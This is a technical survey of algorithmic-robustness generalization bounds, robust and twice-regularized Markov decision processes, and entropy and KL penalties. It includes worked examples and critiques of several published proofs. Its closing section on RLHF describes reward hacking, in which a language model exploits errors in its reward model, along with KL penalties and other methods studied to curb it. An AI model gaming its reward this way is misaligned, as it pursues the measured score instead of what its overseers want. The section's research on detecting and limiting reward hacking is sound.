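The same counting argument also bounds quantiles of the loss. In the numerical example, the median loss on new data lies between the 38th and 62nd percentiles of the training losses, give or take $\varepsilon$. Xu and Mannor also covered samples from a Markov chain, where each point depends on the previous one, provided the influence of the starting point fades quickly. For these samples, their bound shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, although the concentration inequality they cite would support the faster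 rate.

Pseudo-robustness relaxes the definition by allowing some training points to violate it. If 3% of the points violate it, the bound grows by at most $0.03M$. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) uses this relaxation for networks with unbounded inputs, where the exceptions are points outside a chosen bounded region.

### Lasso is robust but not uniformly stable

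Stability compares rules learned from two training sets, whereas algorithmic robustness compares one rule's losses at two points. Uniform stability, the strict version, requires that, for any training set, removing one example changes the loss at every possible test point by at most an amount that vanishes as $n$ grows. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor used data with duplicated features to prove that Lasso lacks this property.

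To see why, suppose Lasso is trained on $n$ examples with features $(1, 1)$ and answer 1, and minimizes the mean squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights. Adding one example with features $(1, 0)$ and answer 1 makes the first feature slightly more useful, so the weights are $(0.9, 0)$. Adding an example with features $(0, 1)$ and answer 1 instead gives $(0, 0.9)$. At the test point $(1, 0)$ with answer 1, the two solutions have absolute errors of 0.1 and 1.

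Removing the added example from either training set leaves the same $n$ examples and so the same rule. At least one of the two removals must therefore change the error by 0.45 or more, however large $n$ is. The two rules' predictions differ only at test points where the two features disagree. If the features always agree in new data, both rules make the same predictions, so the lack of uniform stability does not mean that Lasso generalizes badly.

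Lasso is nevertheless algorithmically robust. Its solution cannot have a higher objective value than zero weights, whose value is the mean squared answer $Y$. With penalty coefficient $\lambda$, the absolute weights therefore add up to at most $Y/\lambda$. If two examples differ by at most $\gamma$ in every feature and in the answer, their absolute errors differ by at most

$$\varepsilon = \left(\frac{Y}{\lambda} + 1\right)\gamma.$$

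In the example, $Y = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, so $\varepsilon = 6\gamma$ whichever of the duplicated features Lasso selects.

### Neural networks and the number of cells

Xu and Mannor applied similar reasoning to a neural network with $d$ layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through an activation function. Let $\alpha$ be an upper limit on the sum of the absolute values of any unit's incoming weights, and $\beta$ the steepest slope of the activation function. If no input changes by more than $\gamma$, no output of the first layer changes by more than $\alpha\beta\gamma$. After $d$ layers, the prediction changes by at most $(\alpha\beta)^d \gamma$.

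This is the $\varepsilon$ that Xu and Mannor state for absolute error. Their proof gives $(1 + (\alpha\beta)^d)\gamma$, because the answers in a cell can also differ by $\gamma$. Neither value depends on the number of units per layer, but both can grow quickly with depth. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and ten layers, $(\alpha\beta)^d$ is 1,024, so the cells must be narrower than 0.001 to bring $\varepsilon$ below one.

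The number of such narrow cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Even cells of side 0.1 in a ten-dimensional unit cube, with two labels, give $K = 2 \times 10^{10}$. For $M = 1$, the second term of the bound then falls below one only with about 28 billion examples. Wider cells reduce $K$ but raise $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is proportional to the width, the bound at the best width in $D$ dimensions shrinks as $n^{-1/(D+2)}$. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many examples.

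A small bound on the gap also does not imply a small error. For example, a filter that marks every email as spam has $\varepsilon = 0$ with one cell for spam and one for legitimate email, and with 10,000 examples the gap is at most 0.03 at $\delta = 0.05$. But the filter is wrong about every legitimate email. A useful guarantee also needs a low training loss, which can be harder to achieve when losses must vary little within each cell.

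### Whether generalization requires robustness

Xu and Mannor also argued that robustness is a "fundamental property" of successful learning, because a weaker form of it is both necessary and sufficient for generalization. Here an algorithm generalizes if the amount by which its expected loss exceeds its training loss vanishes as $n$ grows. It is weakly robust if there is a collection $D_n$ of possible test samples of size $n$ such that a random test sample belongs to $D_n$ with probability tending to one, and the average loss on any sample in $D_n$ exceeds the training loss by at most a vanishing amount.

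Sufficiency holds because samples in $D_n$ have little excess loss, and the others are so improbable that, with a bounded loss, they add little to the expected loss. The proof of necessity defines $D_n$ as the set of all test samples whose average loss is less than the training loss plus a small margin. If the algorithm generalizes, then by the law of large numbers almost every large test sample is in this set.

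This choice selects the favourable test samples by their loss. They need not resemble the training sample, and the definition no longer uses cells. Weak robustness then means only that a large new sample will probably have little excess loss, which restates generalization. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that an algorithm must treat nearby points alike to generalize.

### Replacing the number of cells

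The original bound counts every cell, even if the data occupy only a few. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, replaced $K$, up to a logarithm, with the number $T$ of cells that contain training points. For losses of at most one, their bound on how far the expected loss exceeds the training loss is

$$\varepsilon + (\sqrt{2} + 1)\sqrt{\frac{T \ln(2K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2T \ln(2K/\delta)}{n}.$$

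The empty cells are hard to handle because there may be many of them and their probabilities are unknown. Kawaguchi and colleagues used the fact that the training shares of the occupied cells add up to one. If the true probabilities of these cells are not much smaller than their shares, little probability remains for all the empty cells together. The result is consistent with a 2020 proof by Qian and co-authors that some distributions make the $\sqrt{K}$ dependence unavoidable, because $T$ is large for such distributions.

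The new bound improves on the original only if most cells are empty. In the ten-dimensional example, suppose a million training points occupy only 100 cells. At $\delta = 0.05$, the terms after $\varepsilon$ in the new bound add up to about 0.13, while the corresponding term in the original is 167. If there are only 100 cells in total and 10,000 training points occupy all of them, the new terms add up to 0.86 and the original term is 0.12.

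Kawaguchi and colleagues report that $T$ is far smaller than $K$ on several image datasets, and conclude that their bound is much tighter. That comparison leaves out the constants and the logarithm. In one experiment, they projected about 60,000 images to three dimensions, and the images occupied fewer than 30 of 100 cells. With 30 occupied cells and $\delta = 0.05$, their formula adds 0.16 to $\varepsilon$, while the original adds 0.05.

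They also divided the original pixel space into cells of width 0.1. For MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, this gives $10^{784}$ cells. The improvement is enormous, but the logarithm of the number of cells is still about 1,800. With 60,000 images, the added terms fall below one only if the images occupy at most three cells.

### Guarantees for large networks

Reducing the dependence on $K$ does not reduce $\varepsilon$, the largest difference in loss between a training point and any other possible point in its cell. If the loss counts errors, $\varepsilon$ equals one whenever the rule classifies only one point in such a pair correctly. In *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, Than, Phan and Vu (2024) argue that if the classes overlap, this makes the earlier bounds vacuous (greater than the largest possible error) even for the best possible classifier.

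Suppose, for instance, that 90% of the emails with any given features are spam. The best rule is then to always answer "spam", which has an error of 10%, but $\varepsilon = 1$ if a cell contains both kinds of email. If each cell contains only one label, as in Xu and Mannor's classification examples, this rule has $\varepsilon = 0$. With such cells, a rule has $\varepsilon = 1$ only if its decision boundary crosses a cell.

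Than and colleagues replaced the worst difference with averages over cells, weighted by each cell's share of the training points. They used 10,000 cells to evaluate the bounds on 20 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled images. The networks' actual error rates ranged from 0.16 to 0.30.

| Quantity in the bound | Bound on the error, across 20 networks |
|---|---|
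| Largest loss difference in any cell (Kawaguchi and colleagues) | 1.34 to 1.53 |
| Largest loss difference in each cell, averaged over cells | 1.33 to 1.53 |
| Average loss difference in each cell, averaged over cells | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| Average loss in each cell, averaged over cells | 0.44 to 0.63 |

Averaging over cells alone hardly tightened the bounds. They fell below one only after averages also replaced the worst case within each cell. The tightest bound no longer measures robustness. It uses the average loss on new points from the occupied cells, which is close to the expected loss that the bound is supposed to limit.

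Than and colleagues estimated these averages from 50,000 validation images that the networks had not trained on. The error on those images gives a much better guarantee by itself. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error exceeds the error on 50,000 independent images by more than 0.007 with probability at most 1%. For the network with the lowest bound, this gives an upper bound of about 0.17 instead of 0.44. The new bounds may help to locate a network's errors, but they are poor for certifying its overall error rate.

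Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, sought a bound that can be computed from the training data alone once the cells are fixed. For 30 ImageNet networks with actual error rates of 12% to 30%, they report bounds of 30% to 56%. Each bound is the training error plus an amount that depends on the cells and the number of images in each, but not on the network. This amount was 26 to 37 percentage points in their experiments.

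The theorem cannot be correct as stated, because it allows the model to depend on the training data in any way. A lookup table that stores every training image and misclassifies all others has no training error, so the formula would give an error bound of 37%, although the true error is close to 100%. The proof wrongly treats the training points as independent new draws even after fixing the model trained on them. The reported percentages are therefore not valid guarantees.

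### Adversarially robust networks

Adversarial training makes a network's loss vary less around its training points, which should reduce $\varepsilon$ for small enough cells. But it can also increase the error on ordinary data, because the network may fit the training data less well. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) trained a large network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked test images from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

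The effect depends on the amount of data. Tsipras, Santurkar, Engstrom and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST when there were few training examples. With more examples, ordinary training did better. This fits the view of robustness as a form of regularization, which is most useful when data are scarce.

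Robustness itself can also fail to carry over to new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, the error on attacked training images kept falling while the error on attacked test images rose.

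## The equivalence in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, unlike in classification and regression, each choice influences which situations come next, so an error in the model of the environment can do damage long after the step where it occurs.

### Policies, values and rectangular sets

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem by its states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $r(s,a)$ and probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_s(a)$ of each action in each state. Its value function $v(s)$ is the expected sum of rewards from state $s$ onward, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its size for a discount factor $\gamma$ below one. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

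$$v(s) = \sum_a \pi_s(a)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

To compute $v$, an algorithm can start from any guess and repeatedly replace $v(s)$ with the right-hand side. Each replacement, called a Bellman update, multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Modified policy iteration, a standard way to find the best policy, alternates $m$ of these updates with a greedy step, which switches to the policy that maximizes the right-hand side.

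Users often have to estimate an MDP's rewards and transition probabilities from data. In a robust MDP, an opponent picks the true values from an uncertainty set around these estimates (the nominal model), and the aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case value. This problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Researchers therefore usually assume that the set is rectangular, which means that the opponent's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. An s-rectangular set has one budget per state for deviations from the nominal model, which the opponent divides among the actions, while an (s,a)-rectangular set has a separate budget for every action in each state.

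With a rectangular set, the robust value function satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over the opponent's options on the right-hand side. An algorithm must solve this minimization in every state at every update. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) state that the computation required for a robust update generally grows with the cube of the number of states. They replaced the minimization with a penalty.

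### Uncertain rewards

Suppose the opponent can change only the rewards, and adds a disturbance $\delta(a)$ to the reward of each action in state $s$. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation then changes by $\sum_a \pi_s(a)\,\delta(a)$, the inner product of the disturbance and the policy. The policy plays the role that the weights have in regression. If $\delta$ has Euclidean length at most $\alpha^r$, the largest loss is $\alpha^r \lVert \pi_s \rVert$. For a general set $\mathcal{R}_s$ of disturbances, the largest loss is the support function of $\mathcal{R}_s$ at $-\pi_s$ (Theorem 3.1 of the 2021 paper).

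The proof describes the robust value function as the largest $v$ that does not exceed the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in any state, whichever model the opponent picks. This constraint holds for every model if it holds for the worst one, so it is enough to subtract the largest loss. One step in the 2021 argument wrongly treated the robust update as linear. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) corrected the step in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version of the paper, without changing the result.

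The penalty favours policies that mix actions. With $\alpha^r = 0.1$, the opponent can lower the reward of a deterministic policy by 0.1. Its best attack on a uniform policy over four actions lowers each reward, and therefore the average reward, by only 0.05.

The penalty also simplifies policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy step by step in the direction that raises its value. For uncertain rewards, Derman and colleagues derived a gradient that needs samples only from the nominal model, whereas earlier robust methods sampled from every model in a finite uncertainty set.

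### Uncertain transitions

Now let the opponent also add $D(s'|a)$ to the transition probabilities in state $s$. This changes the right-hand side by

$$\gamma \sum_{a,s'} D(s'|a)\,\pi_s(a)\,v(s'),$$

which is $\gamma$ times the inner product of $D$ with a table whose entries are $\pi_s(a)\,v(s')$. The sum of the squared entries factorizes, so the table has length $\lVert \pi_s \rVert \lVert v \rVert$. If $D$ has length at most $\alpha^P$, the two kinds of uncertainty together give the penalty

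$$\lVert \pi_s \rVert \left(\alpha^r + \alpha^P \gamma \lVert v \rVert\right).$$

Theorem 4.1 is the general result, with support functions in place of norms. Because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function, Derman and colleagues call an MDP with this penalty twice regularized, or an R² MDP. With $\alpha^r = 0.1$, $\alpha^P = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lVert v \rVert = 10$, the penalty is 0.28 for a deterministic policy and 0.14 for a uniform policy over four actions.

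The best robust policy may therefore be random. Suppose that three actions have expected returns of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 before the penalty, and that the factor in brackets is 0.5. Always taking the best action yields $1.0 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Taking the first two with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7 lowers the expected return to 0.957 but also lowers the penalty to 0.357, which leaves 0.6. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022), which Mannor co-wrote, derives the general rule. For Euclidean balls, the best policy takes only actions whose expected returns are above a threshold, with probabilities proportional to the excess. In this example, the threshold is 0.6 and the excesses are 0.4 and 0.3.

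### How much time the penalty saves

Derman and colleagues timed three approaches on a 5×5 grid, where an agent looks for a goal state. They averaged over five random seeds and set $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha^r = 0.001$ and $\alpha^P = 0.00001$.

| Computation | No robustness | R² penalty | Robust solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Modified policy iteration, $m = 1$ | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
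| Modified policy iteration, $m = 4$ | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 98.1 s |

Evaluating a policy with the penalty was 2,740 times faster than with the robust solver. But that solver was a general-purpose program that treated each minimization as a new problem, and the experiment included no specialized robust method, although such methods existed. The paper cites a 2018 algorithm by Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann for uncertainty sets based on the sum of absolute changes. An update with that algorithm takes more computation than an ordinary update by only a logarithmic factor. The timings show that a formula is much faster than a generic solver, but they don't measure its advantage over the best robust methods of the time.

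The experiment also left out the policy norm. It used (s,a)-rectangular sets, for which the penalty is the average of the per-action penalties, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. With equal radii everywhere, that average is $\alpha^r + \gamma\alpha^P\lVert v \rVert$ for every policy, so mixing actions brings no benefit.

### Impossible transition probabilities

The ball of radius $\alpha^P$ can contain disturbances that make the transition probabilities invalid. Suppose that each of 25 states has value 2, so that $\lVert v \rVert = 10$. Moving probability from one state to another then doesn't change the expected value. But with $\alpha^P = 0.02$ and a deterministic policy, the opponent can lower each of the 25 probabilities by 0.004, so that they add up to only 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the missing probability of 0.1 reduces the value by $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.18$,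 which is the whole transition part of the penalty.

Kumar and colleagues called this noise model "unrealistic" and required the changes to add up to zero. The penalty then contains the distance from $v$ to the nearest constant vector instead of $\lVert v \rVert$. In the example this distance is zero, as it should be. The original penalty still gives a valid lower bound on the worst-case value, because the original noise model only adds options for the opponent, but the bound can be too pessimistic. In 2021 Derman and colleagues attributed a growing gap between the R² values and the robust solver's values to the solver's approximation errors. In the 2023 version they added that the gap grows with the radius because the penalty leaves out the constraint that probabilities be valid.

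Probabilities must also not be negative, which limits the radius. Assumption 5.1 of the 2021 paper sets two upper limits on $\alpha^P$. One is slightly below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal{S}|})$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and it ensures that repeated updates converge. For the 5×5 grid this is about 0.022, far above the radius in the experiment. The other is

$$\min_{u,\,z} \; \sum_{a,s'} u(a)\,P_0(s'|s,a)\,z(s')$$

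over non-negative vectors $u$ and $z$ of Euclidean length one, where $P_0$ contains the nominal probabilities. Derman and colleagues wrote that the meaning of this expression in their setting "remains unclear".

The limit is the smallest transition probability in state $s$. The entries of a non-negative vector of length one add up to at least one, so the sum of the transition probabilities weighted by those entries cannot be less than the smallest probability. A vector with a one at the smallest probability and zeros elsewhere attains this minimum. If any transition from $s$ is impossible, the limit is zero and the assumption allows no transition uncertainty there. On a grid where the agent moves only to neighbouring cells, this applies to every state.

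Without this limit, raising the value of a state that the agent cannot reach lowers the value of its current state, because the R² penalty grows with $\lVert v \rVert$. The proof that the greedy policy is optimal requires that higher values never lower an update, so it does not cover the grid experiment, although the values still converge there. Kumar and colleagues set the noise to zero for impossible transitions, so the radius must be small only relative to the probabilities of possible ones.

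### Learning without a model

The 2023 version keeps Assumption 5.1 and adds R² q-learning, a method for unknown environments. Ordinary q-learning estimates the return $q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards a target, the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimated return from the next state. R² q-learning subtracts $\alpha^r + \gamma\alpha^P\lVert v \rVert$ from this target. Derman and colleagues proved that it converges for (s,a)-rectangular sets if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

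They tested it on Mars Rover, a 10×10 grid in which a rover must reach a goal without hitting rocks. One R² update took about 8 microseconds, compared with 1 for ordinary q-learning and 30,000 for a robust version that solves an optimization problem at each update. After training, they made the rover's moves increasingly random. The R² and robust policies were less sensitive to this change than the ordinary one.

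It is unclear why the R² penalty had this effect. All the radii were equal, so once the values have converged, the penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step. In a task that never ends, this lowers every value equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. Mars Rover does end, but the rover's moves were deterministic in training, so the shortest path around the rocks is optimal with or without a modest penalty per step. The difference may have come from how each algorithm chose among equally short paths, or from learning that had not fully converged.

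For larger problems, Derman and colleagues represented $q$ with a neural network and estimated $\lVert v \rVert$ from a batch of stored observations. They trained on three simulated control tasks, with five random seeds each, and then changed physical properties such as gravity or mass. The R² network performed about as well as a robust network, and both usually did better than an ordinary network. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, a learning step took 0.8 milliseconds with the penalty and 7.7 with the robust method. But the estimated norm is a sum over the batch, so it depends on the batch size, and $\alpha^P$ therefore no longer corresponds to a definite set of transition probabilities.

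### What entropy and KL penalties protect against

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already penalize the policy. Some favour randomness by adding the policy's entropy to the reward. Others keep the policy close to a reference policy $d$ with a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_s \Vert d) = \sum_a \pi_s(a)\ln\frac{\pi_s(a)}{d(a)}.$$

Derman and colleagues derived both from uncertain rewards. For the KL penalty, their uncertainty set contains every change to the reward of action $a$ that is at least $-\ln(\pi_s(a)/d(a))$, where $\pi_s$ is the new policy and $d$ is the reference policy. If the reference policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the new policy takes them with 0.8 and 0.2, the opponent may lower the first reward by up to $\ln 2 = 0.69$ but must raise the second by at least $\ln 3 = 1.10$. The largest average loss under the new policy is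 0.33, which is the KL divergence.

This set changes with the policy, so policies are not all evaluated against the same collection of reward functions. It even excludes the nominal rewards unless the two policies are equal. For entropy, every change in the set increases the reward, or leaves it unchanged for an action that the policy always takes, so the set hardly protects against a bad outcome.

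A fixed set gives the same KL penalty. Let the opponent lower the reward of action $a$ by $\Delta(a)$, where negative values are increases, subject to

$$\sum_a d(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)} \le 1.$$

By Jensen's inequality, the average loss minus the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of this sum, which is at most zero. The opponent reaches the maximum with $\Delta(a) = \ln(\pi_s(a)/d(a))$. In the example, the sum is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$. The nominal rewards now belong to the set, and the opponent must offset a reduction for one action with an increase for another. The KL penalty therefore protects against having overrated, relative to the other actions, the ones that the new policy favours. Entropy regularization differs from a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy only by a constant.

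Brekelmans and co-authors derived fixed reward sets of this kind in 2022. Derman and colleagues agree that these give the same worst-case rewards, but argue that the larger sets could make approximate solvers too cautious. They also compare their work with two papers from 2021. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka linked general policy penalties to uncertain rewards, but their formulation uses how often a policy visits each state and action, and does not lead to Bellman updates. Eysenbach and Levine showed that maximizing entropy also gives some robustness to changed transitions, but they treated reward and transition errors separately, and their result for transitions is a bound rather than an equality.

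### Policy gradients and shared budgets

In 2021 Derman and colleagues left policy gradients for uncertain transitions to future work, because the penalty depends on the value function, which depends on the policy. In 2023 Kumar, Derman, Geist, Levy and Mannor solved this problem for rectangular balls. They found that the worst transition matrix differs from the nominal one by a rank-one matrix, and used this to write the gradient explicitly.

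Rectangular sets are convenient but can be too pessimistic, since they allow the worst case to occur in every state at once. If only the rewards are uncertain, an alternative is to bound their changes across all states and actions together. A policy's total return is the inner product of the rewards with the discounted number of times it visits each state and action, so if the vector of reward changes has Euclidean length at most $\alpha$, the largest loss is $\alpha$ times the length of the vector of visits. Gadot, Derman, Mannor and co-authors developed a policy-gradient method for this non-rectangular problem in 2024.

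With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits add up to 10. If a deterministic policy spreads them evenly over 25 states, the vector of visits has length 2, and a shared budget of 0.1 lowers the return by at most 0.2. Separate budgets of 0.1 for each state could lower it by as much as 1. As with the support vector machine, the comparison depends on the size of the budgets.

### The KL penalty in language-model training

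In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and a language model then trains to produce responses with high predicted reward. Most implementations as of 2026 add a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model.

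If each complete response counts as one action, this penalty accounts for the worst case in the fixed reward set. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the worst case lowers the reward of a response by 0.07 if training has doubled its probability, and by 0.69 if training has made it a thousand times as likely. These reductions depend only on the two models' probabilities, so they are the same whether the reward model is reliable on that response or was trained on nothing like it.

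*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar criticism. It describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits how far the language model can move but leaves the flawed reward in place. It also points out that some large-scale training on reasoning tasks succeeds without a KL penalty. However, those runs used rule-based rewards rather than a learned model of human preferences.

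The alternative is to apply the worst case to the reward model's own uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), an opponent chooses a new distribution for the reward $r$ of each response and pays $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the believed one. The worst-case reward is then

$$-\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right].$$

With $\beta = 1$, a response that is certain to earn 1 is worth 1, while one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability is worth 0.57. The coefficient $\beta$ need not equal the coefficient of the language model's KL penalty, because they control different things.

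Experiments suggest that the KL penalty partly makes up for errors in the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty made the policy much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, but the policy did better without it when the reward model was designed to avoid overestimates. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, with a weak reward model, penalizing large gradients during training worked significantly better than the KL penalty.
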